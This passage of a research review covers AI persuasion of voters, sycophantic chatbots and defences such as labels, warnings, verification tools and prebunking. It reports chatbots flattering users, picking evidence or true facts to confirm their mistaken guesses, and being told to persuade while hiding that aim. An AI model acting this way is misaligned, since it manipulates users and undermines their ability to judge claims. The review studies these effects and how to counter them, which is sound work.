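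Believers may not shift by the same number of points. In the first study, average belief rose from about 55 to 69, which multiplies the odds on the theory by about 1.8. An argument of the same strength would move the driver from 80% to 88% on the dirty-air claim, and the campaigner from 20% to 31%. As with corrections, the driver's smaller shift would not mean that she had given the argument less weight.

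Change in belief may also be a poor measure of an AI's effect on people who believe a false claim from the start. Someone who already thinks the council is hiding the readings can't become much surer, but an AI could still give her new arguments to use with her friends or make her quicker to dismiss a correction. She might also be more willing to post than the undecided participants were, since she has less reason to fear being wrong.

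### Outside the laboratory

These experiments paid people to talk to an AI, which a campaign can't easily do. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, once the price of reaching people is included.

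Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 2% of them hold a full conversation with its AI. If each of those 2,000 people moves by 13 points, average opinion across the list moves by about a quarter of a point. Hackenburg and colleagues noted in 2025 that long, fact-heavy conversations persuade best but may be the hardest to get people to hold.

The effects also fade. In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the first conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the earlier experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before a vote or keep talking to them, and it's not yet clear whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

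The AI's effects had faded, but the debater study found that the human persuaders' effects had faded even further, to a level the researchers could no longer detect. The AI could also change behaviour, at least when little was at stake. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. That effect had disappeared about four and a half months later.

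Campaigns have also begun to try this outside the laboratory. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that American campaigns were experimenting with AI texting before the November midterm elections, sometimes to persuade voters. Afterwards, Bode and Groome wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026) that fundamental questions remained about how effective the technology is.

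The best reply to the argument about attention is that many people now start the conversation themselves. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. But most of these conversations probably involve a quick question rather than a fifteen-minute argument, and an ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to persuade the user. The experiments show what could happen if whoever controls a popular chatbot gave it such instructions, not what happens when it makes a mistake.

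A campaign could supply some of the missing field evidence by randomly choosing which voters get texts from its AI, then surveying everyone on the list a month later, including those who never replied. The difference between the two groups would depend on both how persuasive the conversations were and how many voters had one. To study falsehoods that fit what voters already believe, researchers would also need to know those beliefs beforehand, and they couldn't ethically have the AI lie to real voters. They might instead have to study the false claims that chatbots already make by mistake.

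## Does an AI gain influence by agreeing with people or speaking to their values?

People tend to trust a chatbot that agrees with them more than one that argues with them, and a chatbot instructed to agree can make them surer of what they already think. Ordinary chatbots also tend to agree with people, but talking to one did not make people's views on gun control more extreme. In a large experiment on decisions, talking to one moved people away from their first leanings. Arguments matched to a person's values have usually been about as persuasive as other arguments. Few of these experiments measured whether people checked the AI's claims less.

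Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or praise its user. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. A sycophantic chatbot could mislead the driver on Mill Road by making her more certain that the lanes have dirtied the air. It could also earn her trust by agreeing about the lanes and then mislead her about another subject, just as she came to find the unfamiliar news page more believable about libraries. Researchers have mostly tested the first effect.

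### Do agreeing chatbots harden opinions?

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control with it. For one group the model was instructed to validate their view, for another to question it, and for the third it had no special instructions. A control group talked with it about cats and dogs.

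*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the control group, people who talked to a chatbot that agreed with them became 2.68 percentage points more extreme in their attitudes and 4.04 points more certain of them. A chatbot that disagreed made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. A chatbot without instructions had no significant effect on extremity, although the researchers had expected one.

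The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested agreement and evidence separately. Some chatbots supplied facts for or against the person's view, while others only validated or disagreed. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that one-sided facts had the largest effect on attitudes, while validation had the largest effect on how enjoyable people found the conversation. When the chatbots gave no facts, agreeing and disagreeing did not differ in their effect on how extreme people's attitudes were.

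So the flattery alone shifted people's opinions only slightly, by three points. It may still matter, because people preferred the agreeing chatbots and chose to talk to them, and someone who enjoys a conversation may come back for another. The experiments did not test the effect of repeated conversations.

### Which chatbot seems biased?

Rathje and colleagues also found that people viewed the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Both had instructions to take a side, so an even-handed judge would have called both biased. This is the most direct evidence that agreement lowers suspicion.

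The ratings don't show why people gave them. People could have made the same ordinary inference that led the driver to trust the news page. The ratings also don't measure whether people check what a source says, since someone can think a source is unbiased and still look up its claims.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied quarrels rather than politics. They found that, across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute taken from an online forum and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

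After that conversation, people whose chatbot had taken their side rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than people whose chatbot had been critical, and were 10% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had talked to the critical chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had talked to the agreeing one.

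They also trusted the agreeing AI more, by 6–8% for its competence and 6–9% for its integrity, and were 13% more willing to use it again. A warm, humanlike style did not change how much the replies swayed their judgment. People trusted advice less when told that an AI had written it than when told that a human had, but it influenced them just as much.

In the experiment that measured how objective the adviser seemed, agreement had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective. Participants often described the agreeing models as "fair" or "honest". *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, a United Nations University article, reports that people rated the agreeing and critical AIs as equally objective. If so, agreement didn't make the AI look more impartial than criticism did, although it had in the political experiments, and it didn't make people more wary either.

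Cheng and colleagues had no neutral AI for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The higher trust in the AI that agreed could therefore mean that agreeing raised trust, or that telling people they were wrong lowered it.

### Is it a bonus for agreement or a penalty for dissent?

A later experiment points towards the penalty. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. They instructed one version to put accuracy before agreement, one to be gently supportive, and one to agree even if that made it less accurate. The fourth was the default model.

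People trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default, by 0.52 points on a five-point scale, and found it less respectful. But they did not trust either of the two sycophantic versions significantly more than the default, which was already fairly agreeable. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the default finished with the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the accuracy-first version and 9% for the most sycophantic one.

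If this holds generally, a persuader gains little by making an ordinary chatbot more flattering, while a company that makes its chatbot correct people more readily may lose some of their trust. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder. Naveed and Fain changed tone and agreement together, so they can't tell whether people minded the tone or the disagreement.

People changed their opinions in 36–39% of discussions, with no detectable difference between versions. The version may have affected how often they came away less confident, which happened in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 4% of those with the default, but the overall test for differences fell just short of significance.

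### Do people notice?

The most worrying evidence is a small experiment in which agreement did practical harm. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 students who knew a little machine learning to fix two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each program. When a student said something mistaken, one chatbot endorsed the mistake and the other corrected it. Otherwise the chatbots behaved alike.

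With the agreeing chatbot, students kept more of their misconceptions and did significantly worse. They relied on unhelpful advice in 47% of interactions, versus 3% with the correcting chatbot. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference. Students could see how well their programs performed after each change, so they had more feedback than the driver gets from a chatbot about air pollution.

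People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than the others. A gap that large would put the average rating for a highly sycophantic chatbot above about 99% of the ratings the others received.

The two results are compatible. A questionnaire about flattery and uncritical agreement prompts people to look for them, much as asking "Is this accurate?" prompts readers of headlines to think about accuracy. The students, by contrast, were trying to fix a program. They could also detect their chatbot's uncritical agreement only when they were wrong, and they were least able to recognize it then.

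### How agreement misleads a rational learner

Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a person can become certain of something false without vanity or wishful thinking. This can happen even if she follows Bayes' rule perfectly, when a chatbot chooses its evidence to match her guess and she assumes it didn't.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a street with normal air has a high pollution reading on 40% of days and a street with dirtier air has one on 60%. The air on Mill Road is normal, but the driver thinks there is a 70% chance it has become dirtier. She asks a chatbot for 50 days of readings. Each high reading multiplies her odds by 1.5, and each low one divides them by 1.5.

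An impartial chatbot picks days at random and typically gives her 20 high readings and 30 low ones. Her odds fall by a factor of about 58, from 70% to 4% in probability terms. A sycophantic chatbot picks days to match the mix on a dirtier street, with 30 high readings and 20 low ones. Her odds rise by the same factor, which puts her above 99%. Every reading is real in both cases, and her only mistake is to think that the sycophantic chatbot also picked days at random.

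Batista and Griffiths also prove that people learn nothing on average from such evidence if they propose each hypothesis in proportion to its probability. Of 100 people with the driver's evidence, 70 would ask about dirtier air and 30 about normal air. If each keeps getting readings that suit the question, 70 will become sure that the air is worse and 30 will become sure that it isn't. The average belief that the air is worse will still be 70%, even though everyone has become much more certain.

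To test this, the researchers gave 557 people a version of another puzzle by Peter Wason, who devised the card task. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and how confident they were. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that obeyed the rule. If someone guessed "numbers that go up by two", a chatbot told to confirm the guess might show 8, 10, 12, and one told to contradict it might show 2, 8, 14.

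| How the chatbot chose its sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A chatbot with no special instructions misled people about as much as one told to confirm their guesses. People became slightly more confident after using either chatbot, though over 90% of them were wrong. They were guessing a rule about numbers, in which they had no stake, so motivated reasoning is an unlikely explanation.

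The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting chatbots could be due to chance. The confidence comparison is also less reliable than it looks, because 16% of people who saw random sequences never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. And a chatbot asked to run a game may behave differently from one answering a real question.

A fifth chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking enthusiastically, but none about choosing sequences. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the share with the ordinary chatbot, so the praise did not make discovery rarer. As in the political experiments, the choice of evidence seems to matter more than the praise.

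### Can a chatbot mislead with facts alone?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations. Their user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, and each of 100 rounds goes as follows:

1. The user voices one of the two claims. The more she believes a claim, the more likely she is to voice it.
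2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which favours the true claim 60% of the time.
3. The chatbot either reports one piece at random or, with a set probability, gives whatever best supports the claim she voiced, even if it has to invent it.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the report was impartial.

If a user happens to voice the false claim early on, a sycophantic chatbot gives her support for it, which makes her more likely to voice it again. In Chandra and colleagues' study, users almost never became at least 99% sure of the false claim when the chatbot was impartial. This happened significantly more often when the chatbot was sycophantic in only a tenth of rounds, and it happened in half of all conversations when the chatbot was sycophantic in every round.

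They then tried two remedies. The first restricted the chatbot to true statements. False certainty became less common but still increased as the chatbot became more sycophantic, because it could pick whichever fact suited the user. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering, and the chatbot can do it without planning to deceive anyone, simply by pleasing the user in each round.

The second remedy was to make the user aware that the chatbot may be sycophantic and have her estimate how much as she goes along. This helped a great deal, especially when the chatbot was highly sycophantic. The rate of false certainty began to fall once the chatbot was sycophantic in at least 60% of rounds, because its replies followed her opinions so closely that she noticed. A chatbot that was sycophantic in 10–50% of rounds could still mislead her more often than an impartial one.

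When the remedies were combined, the chatbot that told only the truth unexpectedly misled a wary user more than the one that could invent evidence did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected facts leave fewer signs of sycophancy for her to detect.

The simulation shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, whereas the driver might meet the campaigner or see the council's figures. UNU overstates the result by calling the spiral "structurally guaranteed" no matter how sceptical the user is at first. Even the most sycophantic chatbot misled only half of the unsuspecting users, and Chandra and colleagues note that users who start out leaning towards the truth are misled less often.

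### Advice that drew people away from their leanings

The strongest evidence against these fears comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The researchers gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30 that included investing money, estimating a tax bill, sharing cash with a stranger and judging a government policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chatbot or after talking for about three minutes with one, which was either an ordinary chatbot or one told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

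The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, and in all 30 tasks it agreed and flattered more than it disagreed and criticised. Yet people who talked to it ended up less committed to their leanings. Without a chatbot, people with opposite leanings made choices 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth.

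Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% wrongly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

This is probably because the other 38% of considerations told people things they had overlooked. Someone who leans towards investing has probably already thought of the reasons to invest, so a single reason against it may count for more. On tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot.

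Sycophancy still had drawbacks. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the moderating effect disappeared, leaving people's choices about as far apart as if they had decided alone. This chatbot also reduced errors less than the ordinary one, though the difference was not always significant, and it made people more certain that they had chosen well.

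A persuader could leave out the opposing considerations altogether. Across tasks and chatbots, each extra percentage point of supporting considerations was associated with about 0.011 standard deviations more distance between the two groups. If that trend continued to 100%, the chatbot would push people about 0.2 standard deviations further apart than if they had decided alone. This is a guess that extrapolates beyond the data, but it is consistent with Rathje and colleagues' finding that a chatbot told to agree made political views more extreme.

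The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In both, an ordinary chatbot failed to entrench people's views, and one-sided content mattered more than flattery. They differ mainly in what people already thought and knew. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had formed their leaning minutes earlier, about an unfamiliar task, so the chatbot could easily tell them something new. The driver has opposed the bus lanes since they opened and has heard most of the arguments.

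Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which gives companies little reason to increase the flattery. In the opinion discussions, extra sycophancy likewise did not increase trust, so people seem to dislike being contradicted more than they want praise.

### Arguments that fit a person's values

A persuader who wants to change someone's mind can't simply agree with them, but can start from what they care about. Psychologists call this moral reframing: arguing for a position using the audience's moral values rather than the speaker's. In the United States, liberals tend to put more weight on preventing harm and on fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. The Mill Road resident did this when he argued against the lanes on the ground that children's lungs matter most.

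The best-known experiment is in Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), in which 308 people were randomly assigned to read one of three articles. One described the harm that people do to nature, with pictures of tree stumps and a dead coral reef. Another described pollution as contamination, with pictures of filthy drinking water and a forest full of rubbish, and called for a purer environment. The third was about neckties. Liberals who read the harm article cared more about the environment than conservatives who read it, but this difference largely disappeared among people who read the purity article.

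People seldom appeal to their audience's values unprompted. In a 2015 study, Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and only 9% appealed to conservative values. Conservatives writing for liberals did no better. A language model can make such an appeal if an instruction simply names the value, so AI could make these arguments common.

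Early results suggested that AI could gain influence by speaking to people's values. In 2024, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, by Sandra Matz and colleagues, reported experiments with 1,788 people. ChatGPT wrote advertisements and political appeals to suit particular personalities, political leanings or moral values, and people found the messages that matched their own profile more persuasive. But participants were mostly rating messages, and people can rate an appeal highly without changing their minds.

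Experiments that measured opinions have found much smaller effects. In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people, tailoring some to details such as the reader's age and politics. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points and the untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the later chatbot experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added less than one point, far less than telling the model to supply more facts. Lin and colleagues found no clear gain from personalisation in AI conversations with voters.

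In a well-known 2025 study, however, Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in short online debates when it was given basic facts about the person it was debating, such as age, education and politics. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as the human opponents. The estimate was imprecise because the 900 participants were spread over many conditions, and the larger experiments have not found a comparable advantage.

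In the most direct test of appeals to values, *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 American presidential election. An AI fact-checked the claim that each person described. In one version it tailored its information only to the claim, and in the other it also tailored its case to the person's values. Both versions reduced belief more than a control conversation or a plain statement that the claim was false, and their effects did not differ significantly.

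The AI in this experiment told the truth, and even the version that didn't appeal to values answered each person's own claim. The result therefore shows that appealing to values added little to a relevant, factual reply. Such an appeal could still help a weak argument, which has more need of it. The strongest deniers changed their minds most, though they also had the most room to change.

Tailoring might add so little for at least two reasons. It is hard to predict what would persuade someone on a particular question just from knowing that she is a 50-year-old conservative. And in a conversation, she will probably mention what matters to her, so even a chatbot with no profile of her can respond to it. The "untailored" conversations in these experiments may therefore have included a good deal of tailoring.

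### Moving a belief or escaping suspicion

The tailoring experiments mostly measure how much a message has persuaded people by the time they finish reading or talking. A message that fits someone's values could persuade her no more than an untailored one and still do more harm if it makes her less likely to check it.

Suppose two versions of the resident's post each convince 1,000 people that the lanes have dirtied the air. After reading the plain version, 300 of them check the council's readings and drop the belief. After reading the version about children's lungs, only 100 do. In a survey taken right after reading, the two versions would appear equally persuasive, but a week later 700 readers of the plain version would still believe the claim, compared with 900 readers of the other.

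Nobody has shown that appealing to people's values makes them check claims less. It might make them check more, since the campaigner could grow wary of a stranger who seems to know exactly what he cares about. Feinberg and Willer, Hackenburg and Margetts, and Hopkins and colleagues all measured attitudes or beliefs, so a result of "no difference" on those measures doesn't show whether people checked less.

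The evidence about agreement goes a little further. People judged agreeing chatbots less biased than disagreeing ones, and most of the students who did worse with an agreeing chatbot never noticed that it differed from the other chatbot. But it endorsed the students' own mistakes rather than trying to introduce a new falsehood. To test whether agreement makes people less likely to check a new falsehood, an experiment would have to have a chatbot agree with people on one subject and make a false claim about another, then count how many of them looked the claim up.

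## What makes people or systems more likely to catch it?

Prebunking, which warns people about a falsehood before they encounter it, lowered belief in election rumours about as much among voters whose politics the rumours suited as among other voters. Researchers have made this comparison for few other protective measures. In most experiments on warnings about AI, the AI argued against the readers' views, so they already had a reason to doubt it. Tools for checking claims help the people who use them, but people are more likely to check claims they already doubt.

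### Warnings that the AI is biased

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how hearing that a chatbot favours the other side affects its ability to persuade people. In their preregistered experiment, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief they held but most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

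Before the conversation, a control group read nothing. A second group read that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts. Two more groups read that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and one of these also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a leading politician from that party.

In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points after the warning with the photograph, a 28% smaller effect, and by 0.93 after the one without it. The general warning about bias made no detectable difference. The strongest warning did increase scrutiny, since people who saw it wrote more and argued back more. But the AI correcting them had been instructed to be truthful, and more of them kept their mistaken belief.

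Every participant disagreed with the AI, so the experiment can't show whether people would heed the warning when the AI agrees with them. A warning that the AI is biased against their side would probably make its agreement more convincing. Suppose the driver is 80% sure that the bus lanes have dirtied the air, and a chatbot tells her that they have. If she had heard that the chatbot favours the lanes, she might expect it to say this 60% of the time if the claim were true and 5% if it were false, which would raise her belief to 98%. If she had heard that it opposes the lanes, she might put those figures at 95% and 40%, and her belief would rise only to about 90%.

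The useful warning for users would be that the chatbot favours their side. They may not take it seriously, since people in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased. Researchers could test this by warning people that an AI favours their own party and then having it support a false claim they already half believe.

### Labels and disclosures of purpose

Labeling text as AI-written seems to do little to reduce its persuasive effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as paying college athletes, and attributed it to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The messages moved support by almost 10 points on average, and the label made no significant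 difference. The researchers chose policies on which people had weak views, so they did not test arguments that fit strongly held views.

Some earlier experiments seemed more promising. In one, described in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI rather than to a human. But people can think less of an argument and still be persuaded by it. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found that an AI label made a news article about a proposed policy seem less accurate without changing support for the policy.

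In a chat, people may also already know they are talking to an AI without a label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that promoted one of 60 policies, and 98% of those who saw no label knew it was an AI. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in that group and by 13.1 points among people who saw a prominent AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label, a notice that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and the instructions themselves, which included hiding that aim. Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to tell people that they are talking to an AI, which is roughly what the ineffective label did.

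In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found a similar reduction from a general warning. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, they warned some participants that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that models may present only one side of an issue. The warnings reduced how much participants' attitudes changed by 48%. Also telling participants which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference.

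Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's did not. This may be because the first described a motive and the second described a flaw that designers were trying to fix. That is only a guess, since the studies also used different topics and models, but it fits the British result, in which revealing the chatbot's aim mattered and revealing that it was an AI did not.

Orchinik and Rand's AI argued against everyone's starting view, except among people near the middle of the scale, for whom the direction was chosen at random. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr came closer to testing arguments that fit people's existing views, because they assigned each person a policy at random and some already supported it. They found no sign that a person's starting view changed how much the disclosure increased anger or counterarguing, but they did not report the same test for persuasion.

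Supporters argued back less whether or not they saw the disclosure. By the model's estimates, an undecided person who saw no disclosure would score 3.45 out of 7 for counterarguing, while someone who fully supported the policy would score 3.03 after reading it. If counterarguing is what protects people, supporters who read the disclosure would still be less protected than undecided people who didn't.

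Such a disclosure also relies on the persuader being honest about his aims, and the Mill Road resident would be very unlikely to attach one to his own chatbot.

### Tools for checking a claim

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a way to check a chatbot's answer would make people less trusting. Their 477 participants asked an AI assistant a health question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Participants found the false answer more credible when the assistant was designed to be more conversational.

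Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some could click a button to check it, and some had to click the button before continuing. The icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those with a choice clicked it.

People who choose to click may be the ones who already had doubts. The compulsory button avoids this problem because the driver would have to look at the evidence even when the answer pleased her. Liao and Sundar did not compare false answers that people wanted to believe with ones they didn't, so we don't know whether she would look carefully.

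*Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, by Knor, Reiss and colleagues, suggests that people who already trust an AI answer would be unlikely to use an optional tool to check it. The study showed 1,417 Germans AI search answers about the 2024 European elections and asked which they would verify. People chose to verify more often when they already doubted an answer, but not when it carried a disclaimer or cited sources. Highly credible sources made them less likely to check, so a persuader could avoid scrutiny by borrowing a university's name.

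In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded which web pages 199 people opened while answering six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Whether people checked depended more on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, than on the answer they were given. Some always checked and others never did. Consulting another AI was associated with higher accuracy, but searching the web was not. The questions were trivia, such as which country has the most forest per person, so few participants probably cared which answer was right.

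Getting help with every claim may also leave people less able to judge claims alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports a month-long study in which 67 people judged whether news items were real. They did 21% better on average with an AI's help, but by the fourth week their performance without help had fallen by 15.3%.

Protections that work before the reader has to decide or check anything avoid some of these problems. Examples are a published Community Note and an instruction that limits the AI to accurate arguments.

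### Warnings before the rumour arrives

Prebunking also works without the reader having to become suspicious first. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested it on 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned each person to one of two topics, votes by non-citizens or dead people on the voter rolls. Some then read an AI-written article or talked to a chatbot that explained what was wrong with the rumours. Others got AI material on a different subject, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two real articles that spread the rumours and rated their agreement from 0 to 10. About 81% answered again just after the election.

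Many Republicans were inclined to believe the rumours. Republicans' agreement averaged about 7 at the start, compared with 2.5 among Democrats. The table shows how much lower agreement was among people who got the prebunking than among those who didn't.

| Voters | Agreement beforehand | Effect straight afterwards | Effect after the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 2.5 | −0.29 | −0.07 (not significant) |
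| Independents | 4.4 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| Republicans | 7.1 | −0.31 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| All | 4.7 | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Prebunking had almost the same immediate effect across parties, as corrections did in most direct tests. The effect was small, lowering Republicans' agreement by less than a third of a point, far too little to close the gap with Democrats. The later estimates for each party are too imprecise to show whether the effect lasted longer in one than in another.

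Many of these voters had presumably heard such rumours already, since they rated their belief in them before the experiment began. For them, the prebunking was partly a correction. The experiment is good evidence that AI-written rebuttals can lower belief in a falsehood that fits people's existing views, but weaker evidence about the effect of warning people who have never heard it.

Prebunking on one topic also lowered belief in rumours on the other by almost half a point, and most of that effect remained after the election. People may have learned something general about election rumours, or they may have become more doubtful of everything. Their confidence that the national vote would be counted accurately rose slightly at first, by 0.16 points, which is evidence against general doubt. That gain was no longer statistically significant after the election.

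### Corrections from an unexpected ally

A correction can also persuade people when it comes from someone they would not expect to make it. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), Adam Berinsky studied the false rumour that President Obama's health care law would set up "death panels" to decide who deserved treatment. The rumour suited Republicans, who mostly opposed the law. He found that quoting a Republican politician who rejected the rumour could make people of either party more willing to reject it too.

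For Republican readers, this politician was both an ally and a surprising source. Democrats had no party loyalty to him, so his effect on them suggests that surprise matters. A Republican gains little by defending a Democratic president's law, which gives readers of both parties a reason to believe him. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs similarly reported in 2018 that corrections about the scientific consensus on climate change worked best when they came from Republicans speaking against their party's interest.

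A correction can be less effective when people distrust its source. In 2024, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues tested prebunking and debunking on 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Naming the European Commission as the source made no significant difference overall, but debunking that named it reduced the misinformation's perceived credibility less among people with little trust in the European Union. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment is the nearest equivalent for AI. The same model with the same instructions corrected people less well when they thought it sided with their opponents.

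On Mill Road, the driver might listen to another driver who opposed the lanes and had looked up the council's readings and found no change. But that other driver has to exist and be willing to speak. A persuader can also invent such a person, as the resident did with the parents' clean-air group.

### Turning the evidence round

People can also question evidence themselves, even when it supports their views. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death-penalty experiment with new instructions. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The instruction to be objective did not help, but the question about opposite results removed the students' bias towards studies they agreed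 with.

A related exercise worked when people had money at stake. In a 1997 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff, students negotiated as opposing sides in a lawsuit. When students first listed the weaknesses in their own case, 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% in the control group.

These instructions suit claims that fit people's existing views because they prompt people to doubt evidence they would otherwise accept. Remembering to use them is the difficulty. The driver would have to ask herself the question about the Mill Road post just when nothing about it bothers her. Neither experiment examined whether the habit helps people tell false news from true, nor did O'Brien and colleagues' test of a reminder to think critically.

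The question can also mislead people if they apply it to a report's conclusion rather than its method. The driver may reasonably find dirtier air more plausible, but she should check where the sensors were and how long they ran just as strictly whether a report finds dirtier or cleaner air.

A software monitor could apply the test by rewriting the Mill Road post to claim that the lanes had made the air *cleaner*, then assessing both versions. Both are false, so if it flagged only one, it would be reacting to the conclusion.

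### What doubt costs

A measure that makes people doubt everything will stop them believing some falsehoods, but also some truths. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, in *Echoes of Doubt*, showed people videos explaining how AI tools can create political disinformation or art. Viewers then called more news false but were no better at telling true from false. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested 4,976 people in the United States and Britain and found that labeling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate, whether they were true or false.

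The invented reader of political headlines believed 80% of true congenial headlines and 45% of false ones. Suppose a warning makes her more sceptical but no better at telling true from false, so that she now believes 70% of the true ones and 33% of the false ones. If ten headlines in a hundred are false, she stops believing nine true headlines and about one false one. If half are false, she stops believing five true headlines and six false ones. The same warning could therefore be worthwhile on a forum full of rumours and harmful on a reliable news site.

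The experiments on AI warnings mostly measured how far people moved, not whether they moved towards the truth. Fact-checking software rated about 96% of the claims made by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot as accurate, so the disclosure halved the influence of mostly accurate information. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's general trust in AI, but they did not test whether the warning also made people reject good arguments. They suggest studying how to reduce the influence of manipulative AI while keeping the benefits of accurate AI.

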